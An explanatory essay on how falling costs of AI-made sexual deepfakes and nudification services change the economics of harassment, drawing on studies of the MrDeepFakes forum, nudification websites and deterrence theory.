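# How the falling cost of targeted fakes changes the economics of online harassment

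## What a targeted fake costs its maker and its target

A targeted fake is an image, video or voice recording, made with artificial intelligence, that depicts a specific real person in something that did not happen, without that person's consent. News coverage usually calls it a deepfake. The maker is the person who creates, orders or requests the fake, and the target is the real person in it. Most of the fakes that researchers have counted are sexual, and these are usually called synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery, or synthetic NCII. Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, cite reports that 98 per cent of online deepfakes are sexual. The targets are mostly women, so most of the evidence on targeted fakes is about sexual fakes of women.

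Faking a person's image is older than AI. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) traces the practice from darkroom composites through Photoshop to generative AI, with a lower barrier at each step. Sexual deepfakes appeared in 2017, when a Reddit user posted fakes that put celebrities' faces on the bodies of pornography actors, according to Monash Lens' *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers* (2025). Voice fakes have followed. *Deepfake Technology Unveiled* (2025) describes voice-cloning and face-swapping tools that have lowered the financial and technical barriers.

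The fixed cost of making fakes is what somebody must spend once, before the first fake exists, on a model, software, hardware or the skill to use them. The marginal cost is what each additional fake costs after that. In an invented example, a maker spends $1,000 on a computer and on learning to use the software, and each video then takes 50 cents of electricity. The first video costs $1,000.50. After a hundred videos the average has dropped to $10.50, and the next one still costs 50 cents. If a website operator spends that $1,000 instead and opens the tool to 10,000 strangers, each stranger's share of the fixed cost is ten cents, and none of them has to learn anything.

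### The maker's decision

A maker goes ahead when the benefit exceeds all the costs added together:

benefit > price + effort and skill + cost of reaching an audience + expected penalty + moral or social cost

Each term is an amount of money, or the amount the maker would consider equivalent. Few people do this arithmetic before they act, but the rule holds as long as fewer people act when a cost goes up.

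Researchers have analysed the costs and benefits of computer crime for some time. *The Simple Economics of Cybercrimes* (Kshetri, 2006) assesses a hacker's costs and benefits, and argues that the characteristics of criminals, victims and law enforcement agencies reinforce one another in a vicious circle. Kshetri later applied a cost-benefit model to abusive deepfakes. As Han and colleagues summarise it, the model compares financial and psychological benefits with an investment cost, an opportunity cost (what the maker gives up by acting) and a psychological cost. The psychological benefit matters a good deal for harassment, because a harasser often makes no money.

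The *benefit* is whatever the maker wants from the fake. Buyers on the forum that Han and colleagues studied wanted sexual gratification, a sense of power, or standing in a community that regarded the videos as art. Other makers want money or revenge, or want to silence someone. AI does not obviously change any of these motives.

The *price* is what the maker pays a seller or a service, and AI has lowered it. On that forum, sellers and buyers named prices from $1 to $1,500, averaging $87.50. Making a fake also takes less *effort and skill* than it did. Han and colleagues found that people who made their own videos faced three obstacles: getting pictures of the target's face, learning the software, and getting powerful hardware. In South Korea, according to *My body is not your Porn* (2026), perpetrators take everyday photos from women's social media accounts, and generative tools have dramatically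 lowered the technical barriers.

The *cost of reaching an audience* is the effort of getting the fake to people whose opinion matters to the target. Social media had made this easy before generative AI arrived, and a maker who keeps the fake private avoids it. The *expected penalty* is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. AI can lower that chance even though it leaves the law unchanged. The Korean study points out that abuse no longer requires contact with the target or even her awareness, and a woman who does not know about a fake cannot report it.

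*Moral or social cost* covers the maker's own shame and the contempt of other people. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that surveys in several societies find overwhelming condemnation of making and sharing such images, but more leniency towards watching them. This condemnation may not be stable. A researcher quoted by Monash Lens argues that face-swapping tools seen as harmless or "fun" help to normalise the practice and can weaken deterrence.

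Viewers of synthetic NCII often know that it is fake and do not care, so a crude fake is enough. Non-sexual fakes can be different. For example, a forged recording meant to get a teacher dismissed works only if the head of the school believes it, so making one should still depend more on effort and skill.

### Attacks that scale and attacks that do not

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, asked why most people escape most online attacks although they neglect basic security. His answer, in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), depends on how C(N), the cost of attacking N people, grows with N. Herley calls an attack non-scalable if every victim takes separate work, so that twice the victims cost twice as much, C(2N) = 2C(N). In a scalable attack, of which spam is the standard example, doubling the number of victims barely raises the cost, so C(2N) is far below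 2C(N).

Herley takes a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800, and assumes that it just broke even. For the same $2,800, an attacker who spends an hour of minimum-wage labour on each victim can reach 386 people. The attacker can make up the difference only by picking victims who are worth far more than average, and since just 1.8 per cent of Americans have above-average wealth, the rest aren't worth the effort.

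Tailoring an attack to its victim makes it more likely to succeed. Herley cites a test in which 16 per cent of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72 per cent for a personalised one, which is 4.5 times as many. But in the spam campaign, that improvement would have paid only if tailoring added less than about two thousandths of a cent per message, so tailoring was worth doing only if it was entirely automatic. Herley later gave a general rule in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), that attacks which need knowledge of the target usually do not scale.

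Almost all the work of making a targeted fake is tailoring it to the target's face or voice. When people did this by hand, it was a non-scalable attack, and Herley's argument explains why makers mostly targeted famous people. Image generators automate the work, so personal harassment is becoming more scalable. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report that fakes increasingly depict people with no public profile, often from the maker's own school or workplace.

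Targeted fakes are still not fully scalable. Somebody has to choose each target and find a photograph, and under Herley's strict definition, an attack is not scalable if any of the effort grows in proportion to the number of targets. Most harassers do not want a million targets anyway. The number of makers can still grow, because one tool can serve a great many people who each want to target one person.

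Herley says his analysis covers only attackers who want money. Such an attacker has to find victims worth attacking and then turn access into cash, and Herley thinks both steps are hard enough to stop many attacks that are technically easy. A classmate with a grudge faces neither problem, because he already knows whom he wants to hurt and succeeds once the picture circulates. The difficulty of making the fake therefore protected people more in harassment than it does in fraud, so losing that protection matters more.

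### Punishment as a price

The economist Gary Becker supplied the reasoning behind the expected-penalty term in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility (the value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability) exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. With p for the probability of conviction, f for the punishment in money terms, Y for the gain from the offence and U for the value that the person puts on an outcome, the expected utility is

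p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

For somebody indifferent to risk, the expected payoff is Y − pf, where Y is the gain from the offense, p is the chance of being punished and f is the fine, so p and f matter only through their product. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) gives the example of a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine, which is an expected punishment of $100.

On that reading, a rare but severe penalty deters as well as a mild and likely one, and costs the state less. Becker and Stigler both saw problems with this. People with experience of the courts generally held that certainty deters more than severity, and Becker showed that this follows if offenders like risk. He cited estimates for seven felonies across American states in which the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect. The estimates covered crimes such as robbery and car theft in the 1960s, so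 the result may not apply to a teenager making fakes on a phone. Stigler worried that harsh penalties for small crimes would fail to deter larger ones. A thief who loses his hand for taking five dollars may as well take $5,000, and a maker who faces the same sentence for one fake as for a hundred has no legal reason to stop at one.

### A thousand possible makers

In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 people could each make one fake of somebody they know. Each decides what the fake is worth to them after subtracting effort, qualms, and the cost of reaching an audience. Ten people value it at $150, 40 at $20, 100 at $5, 150 at $1.75, and 300 at 50 cents. The remaining 400 value it below zero and would not make one even if it were free.

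We can now vary the price of a fake, then add either a one-in-1,000 chance of a $1,000 fine, which is an expected penalty of $1, or a short wait that forces the maker to come back later, a nuisance equivalent to a 60-cent charge.

| Makers who go ahead | Price $90 | Price $1 | Price zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price alone | 10 | 300 | 600 |
| With a $1 expected penalty | 10 | 150 | 300 |
| With a wait worth 60 cents | 10 | 300 | 300 |

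At $90, close to the forum's average, neither obstacle reduces the number of makers, because the ten people who pay that much want the fake badly. At zero, either obstacle halves the number of makers, because a zero price brings in people who barely want a fake, and a small obstacle is enough to deter them. Herley makes a related point about spam, which even a tiny charge per message would make unprofitable.

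How far this holds depends on the 300 people who value a fake at 50 cents. If nobody valued one at between zero and $1.75, the wait would deter no one at any of the three prices in the table. The effect also depends on the kind of delay. If a night's wait halved everyone's interest instead of being a nuisance, all ten buyers at $90 would drop out, because a fake would then be worth only $75 to them. All 600 people who would make a free fake would still do so, because they would still have some interest. And if a tool with no wait is one click away, a maker can avoid the wait by switching to it.

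The penalty's weakness is that somebody has to enforce it. Becker approximates the activity of police and courts by the number of convictions, which is the probability of conviction, p, multiplied by the number of offences. The cost of enforcement rises with both. Suppose that the authorities can afford to convict one maker in 1,000 when ten people act. With the same budget and 600 makers, the chance falls to one in 60,000 and the expected penalty to less than two cents, so all 600 go ahead. Cheap fakes can therefore weaken deterrence even when the legal penalty stays the same.

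A maker's risk of conviction rises with the number of fakes he makes. A willing maker who pays nothing for the next fake stops only when another is worth nothing to him, so 600 makers may produce many thousands of fakes. Stigler gives the chance of at least one conviction in n offences as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of conviction for each offence. If p is one in 1,000 and each fake's chance of discovery is independent of the others, a maker of 100 fakes runs a risk of about 9.5 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for someone who makes one.

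### The target's side

The maker's decision rule leaves out the harm to the target. Becker treats an offence as an activity that harms other people, and the offender has no reason to consider that harm unless they face punishment for it.

A target has to find the fake, report it to each site that carries it, and check again later. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes people regenerating, altering and reposting fakes after sites remove them, while the target bears part of the burden of proving them false. McGlynn and Toparlak (2024) write of anxiety, trauma and constant vigilance against further abuse, and say that for many women the making of the image itself feels like an assault. Names, addresses and workplaces are often posted with the pictures, which can lead to stalking. Some targets lose income, and some withdraw from public life. In one Indian case, an engineer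 made a fake persona from a real woman's likeness and sold images of it to subscribers. Police arrested him in July 2025, after five years. By then pornographic websites had indexed the woman's name, and she retreated from public life, the Pulitzer Center reported.

None of these costs depends on what the maker spent. A modest estimate of five hours spent searching and reporting, at $20 an hour, puts each target's loss at $100, not counting distress. Among the invented thousand, if a fake costs $90, ten makers spend $900 in total and their targets lose $1,000. At $1, 300 makers spend $300 and their targets lose $30,000. If fakes are free, 600 makers spend nothing and their targets lose $60,000.

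A glut of fakes could well help a politician in a forged video, because a public that assumes every shocking picture is false might stop caring about any of them. Herley found something similar with stolen passwords and hijacked computers, whose value dropped as the supply grew. A glut would help the target of a sexual fake less, because the research that Han and colleagues review finds that emotional, reputational and financial harm does not depend on how realistic the fake is.

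Hash matching may also save the target some work. A site can compare digital fingerprints to recognise copies of a known image, so one report can deal with many copies. But a newly generated picture of the same woman is not a copy, so she may have to report it separately.

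## Fakes made to order: the MrDeepFakes forum

People who cannot make a fake themselves can commission one. The website MrDeepFakes was the most prominent place to do so from 2018 until it closed in May 2025. It showed sexual deepfakes, supposedly only of celebrities, and had a forum where members swapped technical help and made videos for one another, for money or for free.

MrDeepFakes opened eight days after Reddit banned the original deepfakes community on 7 February 2018. Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Studying the Online Deepfake Community*. From the start of 2020 to August 2021, the new forum averaged about 725 posts a month, roughly 9.5 per cent of the number posted in the Reddit community's busiest month. Total activity may have fallen less, because some people moved to chat groups that the researchers left out. Reddit had removed the technical advice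 and the requests for fakes together, and both moved to a single independent site. Timmerman and colleagues call this a cautionary tale about blanket bans.

Public requests for videos more than tripled after 2021. Han and colleagues, who presented their study at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, collected the site's public pages in October and November 2023. They counted 42,986 videos and identified 3,803 people in them. Visitors had watched the videos more than 1.5 billion times. Only 657 users had uploaded over 95 per cent of the videos, an average of about 62 each in just under six years. In Herley's terms, this business was non-scalable because each new video took a skilled person's time.

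### How an order worked

Buyers posted in the forum's request section, usually naming the person they wanted in the fake and sometimes pointing to pictures of her. Sellers replied in the thread or by private message, and the two sides normally agreed on the price in private. Han and colleagues found 830 paid requests and 411 unpaid ones. Of the paid requests, 94.7 per cent got a reply, typically within 16 hours, compared with 72.9 per cent of the unpaid ones, typically after five days. Even then, people could ask for a fake without paying, but they usually waited longer and were less likely to get a reply.

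Only about 228 users had publicly answered a request of either kind, and ten to fifteen of them answered a disproportionate number. One seller replied to 531 requests. Most of the 707 buyers appeared only once, although satisfied buyers may have returned to the same seller in private.

Timmerman and colleagues estimated that 98.5 per cent of demand on the forum was for non-consensual sexual fakes. Han and colleagues found only four requests for non-sexual videos in a sample of 263 paid requests, and only 43 political figures among the 1,942 people who appeared most often. The forum is therefore poor evidence about forged speeches or workplace recordings.

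### What a fake cost

Few people discussed money in public. Han and colleagues searched 2,863 paid requests and replies for currency symbols. After removing spam and irrelevant posts, they found 58 that stated a price a buyer would pay or a seller would accept. The average price in those posts was $87.50. About 35 per cent of the prices were at least $100, and about 12 per cent were at least $200.

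The lowest price, $1, was for a one-minute video, ready in half an hour, and the seller excluded one kind of scene that the software handled badly. The highest, $1,500, was a moderator's suggestion for a film scene that the moderator thought AI could not manage and that would require hiring a special-effects professional for at least two weeks. If the average includes that figure, which was not for a deepfake, leaving it out would lower the average to a little over $60.

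Another moderator warned buyers against fakes priced at $10 to $50, saying nobody could deliver quality for so little. That moderator also sold videos, and so had an interest in discrediting cheaper sellers. The warning may have been correct, but it is weak evidence of what a decent fake cost to make.

Han and colleagues could not tell whether prices had changed over time, because much of the bargaining was private. One senior member of the forum thought AI had allowed people with less time and skill to make fakes, and had made it harder to earn money from them. This is one person's impression, but economists would expect earning money to get harder when more people can do a job.

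In the 31 posts that gave a video's length, length correlated only weakly with price (0.29) and accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in price. Buyers would pay more for a video with several targets or awkward camera angles. They would also pay more for a male target, because collections of men's faces were scarcer. Buyers who supplied their own collection of pictures could pay less. About 12 per cent of the sampled requests asked for high quality, and only 1.9 per cent mentioned speed.

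The market had split into quick, crude fakes and slow, expensive ones that members called art. Automated services were already taking over the crude fakes, which left the forum's sellers with the difficult work.

### What the seller supplied

The most important material was pictures of the target's face. Experienced members recommended using between 3,000 and 15,000, which were tedious to sort and prepare. Members shared their finished collections, and only two of the 711 threads offering one asked for money. Of the 326 threads requesting a new collection, about 40 per cent got any reply and 8 per cent got a link to files.

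This helps explain why celebrities dominated the site. For a famous actress, someone had already done the one-time work of collecting images of her face, and every later maker could reuse them. Anyone making a fake of a colleague or a former girlfriend had to do that work alone. The video counts only partly fit this explanation. The ten most popular targets appeared in 400 to 900 videos each, but more than 40 per cent of all targets appeared in just one.

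Sellers also knew how to use the software. The main programs were free but difficult, and half the threads in the sections on sexual videos were about getting them to work. Forum members also shared this knowledge for free. Four in five questions got an answer, half of those answers came within 3.4 hours, and people whose accounts were less than 45 days old asked nearly 40 per cent of the questions. A patient maker could therefore learn for free, and the buyers were people who preferred paying $87.50 to practising for months.

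Hardware was another obstacle. One member complained that importing a suitable graphics card cost too much in his country, and another that running one day and night would cost too much in electricity. Some rented computing power over the internet instead. In 2019 a member wrote that a free Google service did in an hour what had taken his own machine a day. Google banned deepfake training on the service in May 2022. Some members found ways to continue, while others gave up on it or looked for paid alternatives. Han and colleagues conclude that such bans do not end the abuse but make it harder and more expensive, perhaps enough to turn away people with less money or skill.

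### How a buyer could trust a seller

A buyer who pays an anonymous stranger for an illicit video cannot easily go to court if the video is bad or never arrives. The site dealt with this by awarding a badge to "verified" creators. Applicants had to show that they had the tools and data, describe how they worked, and have at least three videos on the site, an account at least 30 days old and no warnings from moderators. Verified creators could sell downloads, advertise on the forum and publish videos without waiting for moderator review.

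By late 2023 the forum had 488 verified creators, 55 of whom had answered paid requests. The verified badge indicated that a seller was competent and in good standing, but not whether the people in the videos had agreed to appear. It also exempted the most productive creators from the only check that might have caught a forbidden target.

Sellers also built reputations by showing their work. Nearly a fifth of their replies to paid requests linked to earlier videos, and about a quarter of the video descriptions on the public site gave contact details or invited private messages. The public videos were partly advertisements, so competition for customers gave sellers a reason to publish fakes that nobody had ordered.

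### Why people bought

Nearly a quarter of the 263 sampled requests mentioned the buyer's sexual pleasure. In 7 per cent, the buyer argued that the video would fill a gap on the site, and ten requests treated the fake as a work of art. The evidence that buyers wanted power is only anecdotal. One buyer thought that a woman had a huge ego and hoped the video would humble her, and sellers replied with interest. These are only the reasons buyers gave in public, and someone planning to blackmail a former partner would have had good cause to hide it.

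Most buyers did not know the woman whose fake they ordered, unlike former partners who post real intimate pictures out of revenge. Whether the buyer knows her does not change the harm to her, but it affects what might deter him. A fan who thinks of himself as a patron of the arts may respond to different arguments than a man who wants to hurt someone.

The forum could also ease a buyer's conscience. Timmerman and colleagues read 148 discussion threads and found a vocal group who thought making sexual fakes without consent was unethical. Others replied that a video is not violence, that people had been pasting faces onto bodies for decades, or that they would be flattered to be the target themselves. The same members consistently opposed using deepfakes for fraud. A hesitant newcomer found these excuses next to the technical help, which lowered the moral barrier to making a fake.

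### The celebrity-only rule and private people

The site's rules allowed fakes only of celebrities, and defined a celebrity as someone with more than 200,000 followers on TikTok or 100,000 on one of several other platforms. Han and colleagues checked the 1,942 people who appeared most often and found that 271 of them, or 14 per cent, did not meet this definition. They found no online presence for 29 of these people and no account with enough followers for the other 242.

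Some of the 271 were public figures, including 38 Guatemalan newscasters who appeared in more than 300 videos by two uploaders. A newscaster is on television every day but doesn't have a film star's money or lawyers. The count of 271 could also be too high, because some targets may have deleted their accounts after finding the fakes, or too low, because the researchers checked only the half of the targets who appeared most often, and private people are more likely to be in the other half.

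Moderators enforced other rules no better. The site banned videos that showed celebrities in scenes of rape, abuse or humiliation, but searches for related terms turned up 1,017 videos, or 2.4 per cent of the total. Moderators also left up a request that appeared to seek sexual images of children, although nobody answered it publicly.

The main protections for private people were the price and the need to find a willing seller. Of the thousand hypothetical makers in the previous section, only ten would remain at a price near the forum's average. The buyer also had to tell a stranger whom he wanted faked, and the stranger could refuse. When someone asked for a fake of himself, a moderator warned him that certain creators would want proof of his identity first.

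But a buyer needs only one seller to agree. If each seller refuses nine in ten requests for fakes of private people, and a buyer asks ten sellers who decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A single seller on the forum answered 531 requests, so refusals by other sellers could do little to stop buyers.

In eight of the 263 sampled requests, the buyer said the target was not a celebrity. One of these was for a girl the buyer "liked" and another was for the buyer's partner. Verified creators answered both, and no moderator objected. The buyer who asked for a video of his partner later thanked the seller for delivering it within a week from only a few photographs.

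Eight requests in 263 is about 3 per cent, but the true share was probably higher. One request in nine did not identify the target, and a good deal of business took place in private. The forum also claimed to screen uploads of people who were not famous. A video of somebody's ex-wife would go to the buyer without appearing among the 43,000 videos that the researchers counted.

Quartz found similar requests in 2019 on a deepfake forum that it did not name. One user offered to pay for a video of a female friend, and another wanted one of his "high school sweetheart". A third posted several selfies of a young woman and asked for help digitally removing her clothes. Someone replied that he could try if he had better photos. Photo quality was the only obstacle he mentioned, and a tool that worked from one ordinary photo would have removed it.

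### Commissions elsewhere

Volkert and Ajder (2020), in *Analyzing the Commoditization of Deepfakes*, examined hundreds of marketplaces, forums and chat rooms, including more than 200 on the dark and deep web. They found one notable dark-web seller and concluded that there was little public demand for criminal deepfakes other than sexual ones. Their only comment on prices is that they "varied greatly". Price figures from that period come from Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019), in *The State of Deepfakes*, and from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, which came across a seller on a hacking forum. The security company Kaspersky (2023) later looked at darknet forums. The most recent figures come from Dawoud, Cuevas and Sundara Raman (2026), in *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces*, a study of sexual AI services on Fiverr, an ordinary website for hiring freelancers.

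| Market | What the seller offered | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forums and marketplaces, 2019 | Face-swap video | $30 | Ajder and colleagues |
| Forums and marketplaces, 2019 | Cloned voice | $10 per 50 words | Ajder and colleagues |
| A hacking forum | Deepfake video | $20 per minute | Mishcon de Reya |
| MrDeepFakes, up to 2023 | Mostly sexual videos of celebrities | $87.50 on average | Han and colleagues |
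| Darknet forums, 2023 | Deepfake video, often for cryptocurrency scams | $300 to $20,000 per minute | Kaspersky |
| Fiverr, late 2025 | Sexual AI content, basic package | Median between $10 and $25 | Dawoud and colleagues |

This table can't show a trend in commission prices, because the products differ, the figures mix averages with medians, and a basic package on Fiverr may hold only a few still images. But the price gap between sexual fakes and fakes for scams is too wide for these differences to explain, even allowing for Kaspersky's interest in making the threat look serious. Unlike a sexual fake, a scam video fails unless somebody believes it.

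Dawoud and colleagues found 593 Fiverr listings for sexual AI content in November 2025, although Fiverr prohibits it. The true number is higher, since a hand check showed that their method missed more than a quarter of such listings. In early 2020, most of the deepfake sellers that Volkert and Ajder identified on Fiverr and similar sites said clearly that they would not do pornographic work. Three-quarters of the 2025 sellers had joined Fiverr that year. Fewer than half the listings had ever made a sale, and among those that had, the median estimated revenue was $60.

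It is hard to say how many of these sellers would fake a chosen real person. About 83 per cent of the listings offered something that could be used that way, such as swapping faces or working from a reference photo, but only 1.4 per cent said the customer must supply photos. That leaves a range from about eight listings to about 490. Many sellers instead offered to create an invented woman whose pictures the customer could sell on adult subscription sites, and the researchers could not see what anyone delivered.

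About a fifth of the listings were offers to train a custom model, a small add-on that makes an image generator consistently reproduce one face, which can be a real person's. These packages cost up to $600, far more than a single fake, but the buyer pays once and can then make as many pictures as he likes, so the seller can refuse only before the first one is made.

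## Nudification websites and bots

A nudification service is a website, app or bot that uses software to turn an uploaded photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. A buyer on MrDeepFakes had to find somebody willing to make the fake, but a nudification site has no human seller who could refuse the request.

### How software replaced the hired maker

Diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator, take much less skill to use than the face-swapping programs of the MrDeepFakes years, according to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the message board 4chan. These models can redraw part of a photo to match the rest, and developers released several with open weights, which means anyone can download and run them.

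*A Revealing Picture* (Lakatos, 2023), a report for the network-analysis company Graphika, attributes nudification's growth from custom work on niche forums into an automated business mainly to these models. An operator can adapt a free model instead of training one from scratch. The fixed cost is that of adapting the model and building a website, and each image then takes only seconds of computing. If renting a graphics card costs an assumed $2 an hour, an image that takes 15 seconds costs about 0.8 cents to compute.

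The most detailed study of these websites is Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues' *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (2025). In July 2024 they examined 20 easily found nudification sites and recorded what each one offered, charged and asked of its users. For ethical reasons they uploaded no photos, so the study covers what the sites advertised but not the quality of the images they produced.

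On one of the 20 sites, a human "expert" edited the customer's photo with AI tools for $20, or more if the customer wanted something more explicit. The other 19 sites were automated and charged an average of 31 cents an image. The human-edited pictures may have been better, so labour might not explain the whole price gap. But only one site used a human editor, which suggests that few customers would pay about 65 times as much for human editing.

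Nudification is easy to automate because every customer wants roughly the same change made to a different photo. Nine of the 20 sites also sold sexual scenes, but customers chose them from a menu. A forged recording is harder to sell this way because the maker has to invent something the target might plausibly have said. The low prices on nudification sites are therefore a poor guide to the cost of a convincing non-sexual fake.

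### What a user no longer needs

*The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025), an article about the same research, reports that a nudification site needs one photo of the target instead of thousands, and that some sites offered to fetch it from Instagram. The user doesn't need to train a model or understand what one is, and doesn't need a powerful graphics card because the computing happens on the operator's machines. On some sites the picture was ready in about 15 seconds.

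Users also don't need to deal with a seller. Ten of the 20 sites asked visitors to register only when they tried to buy something or make an image, and four let them make one without first creating an account. Someone who would have been embarrassed to tell a stranger which colleague he wanted to see naked no longer has to, so automation reduces embarrassment as well as the price.

None of the 20 sites verified that the person in the photo had consented. Gibson and colleagues found that ten mentioned consent, seven of them while confirming the user's age or before making an image, and three only in their terms of service.

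Gibson and colleagues suggest that nudification services could check consent by borrowing the methods adult websites already use to verify performers' identities. But a check would bring back a cost for each new target. If an employee earning $12 an hour took five minutes to examine a person's documents, the check would cost $1, three times the average price of an image. It would also turn away every customer whose target had not agreed, and these sites seem to be built for such customers. One site invited users to upload a photo of somebody they loved but did not dare talk to.

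Children face few obstacles to using nudification websites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) covers 181 websites, 163 of which seemed to be accessible from the United Kingdom on 1 April 2026. Only two of those 163 had measures to verify that users were adults. Another 61 asked visitors to click a button confirming their age, and 100 did not ask about age. British law had required robust age checks on pornographic sites since July 2025.

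Kaylee Williams, a doctoral candidate at Columbia Journalism School, studied 29 apps whose stated rules required both users and the people in the photos to be adults. She started with 101 and excluded those without such rules for ethical and legal reasons, then removed defunct, duplicate and Russian-language apps. Bernard (2025) reports in *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI ‘Undressing’ Apps* that all 29 could make sexual images of women, but only 12 could make them of men. The others gave men female bodies. Almost half had some procedure for removing images, which in some cases explicitly covered images made without consent.

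All but one of the 29 apps had a privacy policy, which typically promised to delete users' images soon. That reassures a maker who fears exposure, which is part of his expected penalty. It is unclear whether the operators keep the promise. Gibson and colleagues found no information on the 20 sites they studied about what happens to uploaded photos, and only one site let users delete their accounts.

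### What an image costs

The published prices do not agree with one another, partly because the researchers measured different things.

| What the buyer gets | Price per image | When and where |
|---|---|---|
| Automated image on the cheapest paid plan | $0.31 on average, from $0.06 to $1.00 | 19 websites, 2024 |
| Image from a $15 plan that allows 900 | Under $0.02 if the buyer uses them all | One website, 2024 |
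| Image edited by a person | $20 | One website, 2024 |
| Image paid for with credits | $0.10 to $0.50 | Websites, 2026 |
| Image or video from a bot | From about $1 | Telegram, 2026 |

The 2024 prices come from Gibson and colleagues, and the plan with 900 images conflicts with their minimum of 6 cents. A larger conflict is that their later article gives an average of 64 cents, more than double the 31 cents in the full study, without explaining the change. Including the human-edited site would not explain it, because the average would then be about $1.29. The 31-cent figure is more reliable because the study states which sites and plans it covers.

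The 2026 prices come from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which also writes that services offer content for "as little as $1 per picture". This conflicts with its price of 10 cents for an image bought with credits. Most likely, $1 is about the least a person can spend on a single picture, for example from a bot, while the lower prices apply to people who buy in bulk, but the institute does not explain the difference. Its example of 500 credits for $9.99 works out at 2 cents a credit, so at its own prices an image must use at least five credits.

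The institute also writes that competition has driven prices down significantly. But its range of 10 to 50 cents per image includes the 2024 average of 31 cents, so the two studies show no clear fall in price over those two years. Prices could still drop a lot, since computing seems to cost a cent or less.

Few customers can buy just one image at these prices. Only six of Williams's 29 apps sold single images or small bundles of credits. The cheapest monthly plans that Gibson and colleagues recorded cost between $1 and $30, and the institute found typical subscriptions of $9.99 to $19.99 a month. Of the thousand invented makers in the first section, 600 would pay 31 cents for one fake, but only 50 would pay $9.99. Subscriptions therefore keep out many casual makers who would pay the average price for one image. A bot that sells one image for $1 would attract 300 of the thousand.

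Once somebody has subscribed, he has an incentive to make more images. Four of the 20 sites sold everything for a single price, averaging $16 a month, or 35 cents an image. That implies about 46 images a month. A subscriber who wanted only one can make the other 45 at no extra cost, so he has little reason not to try a photo of somebody else.

### Free trials, credits and extras

Nearly every service offers some free use. Twenty-six of Williams's 29 apps had a free trial or a free tier, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that services typically allow one to five free images before charging. This freemium model lets customers who doubt that an anonymous site will deliver see a sample before paying. MrDeepFakes addressed the same doubt with badges for trusted sellers. The doubt is reasonable, because Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* reports that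 some advertisements for nudification lead to services that never produce the promised pictures.

Eight of the sites that Gibson and colleagues studied offered free nudification, and all eight blurred the result or covered it with a large watermark. Some people would share such an image anyway, but at least in 2024, anyone who wanted a clean one generally had to pay a small amount.

Operators then charge for extras. Ten of the 20 sites sold a place nearer the front of the queue, eight sold faster processing and seven sold better quality. Seven removed the watermark only for customers on the most expensive plan. Four charged for saving earlier images and two for deleting them. These extras cost operators little and bring in more money from the customers who want them most.

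Some services also reward customers for recruiting others. Five of the 20 sites gave users two or three free images for each new person they got to register, and about two-thirds of Williams's apps offered discounts or credits for recruitment. On TikTok, the institute found people who said they received free credits for every video they posted about a service. For a teenager without a bank card, posting a video may be easier than paying $10. The service also gains an advertisement from someone who seems to be an ordinary user.

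### How large the market is

Lakatos counted more than 24 million visitors to 34 nudification providers in September 2023. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted a monthly average of 40.1 million visitors to 181 sites between December 2025 and March 2026, about 67 per cent more. One of those sites had over 9 million. Both counts rely on estimates from Similarweb, a company that models web traffic, and add up visitors site by site, so someone who visits three sites counts as three visitors.

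Some of the increase probably comes from a broader definition. The institute included face-swapping, image-editing and clothes-changing websites if they could also produce sexualised images. Some visitors to these sites must have wanted only to change a background or try on clothes virtually. On the other hand, the institute had no traffic data for 21 of the sites and covered only sites that ordinary searches could find.

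Figures for the best-known services suggest slower growth. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* puts traffic to ten leading nudification sites at just over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 per cent more than six months earlier. The institute's ten busiest sites had 161 million visits in three months, or about 54 million a month, so the two lists must contain very different sites. Demand had clearly not collapsed since 2023, but these figures don't show how much it grew.

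Some nudification services run as bots on the messaging service Telegram, where a user sends a photo to an automated account and gets the altered image back in the same chat. Lakatos found 52 Telegram groups that gave access to nudification services and together had at least a million users in September 2023. The institute identified at least 36 nudification bots in March 2026. Private groups are largely invisible to researchers, so the true number is probably higher.

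These counts don't show how many visitors made a fake. If one in a hundred did, 40.1 million visitors would include about 400,000 people making fakes each month. If one in a thousand did, there would be about 40,000.

### Why operators spend on finding customers

An operator whose images cost almost nothing to make can spend most of its revenue on finding customers. Suppose two businesses each receive about $20 from a customer. The first pays an editor $15 to produce one picture. The second sells 65 automated images at 31 cents each and spends 0.8 cents on computing for each one. If both pay a 40 per cent commission to whoever referred the customer, the first loses $3 and the second keeps about $11.50.

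| | Human editor | Automated website |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Cost of making the images | $15.00 | $0.54 |
| Left before finding the customer | $5.00 | $19.46 |
| Left after a 40 per cent commission | −$3.00 | $11.46 |

The editor's business loses money on every customer it finds this way. The automated business could spend up to $19.46 to find a customer before it lost money on the sale, and more than $58 if he bought the same package three times. The editor's wage is invented, but at any wage above $12 the commission turns the editor's sale into a loss.

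Eight of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues examined had affiliate programmes, which pay outsiders a share of what new customers spend. The six that published the share paid between 25 and 50 per cent. People who promote nudification bots on Telegram claim to earn 40 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Nudifying bots, deepfakes and automated archives*. To profit from the customers its affiliates bring in, a site that pays 50 per cent must cover its other costs with the remaining half of what they spend.

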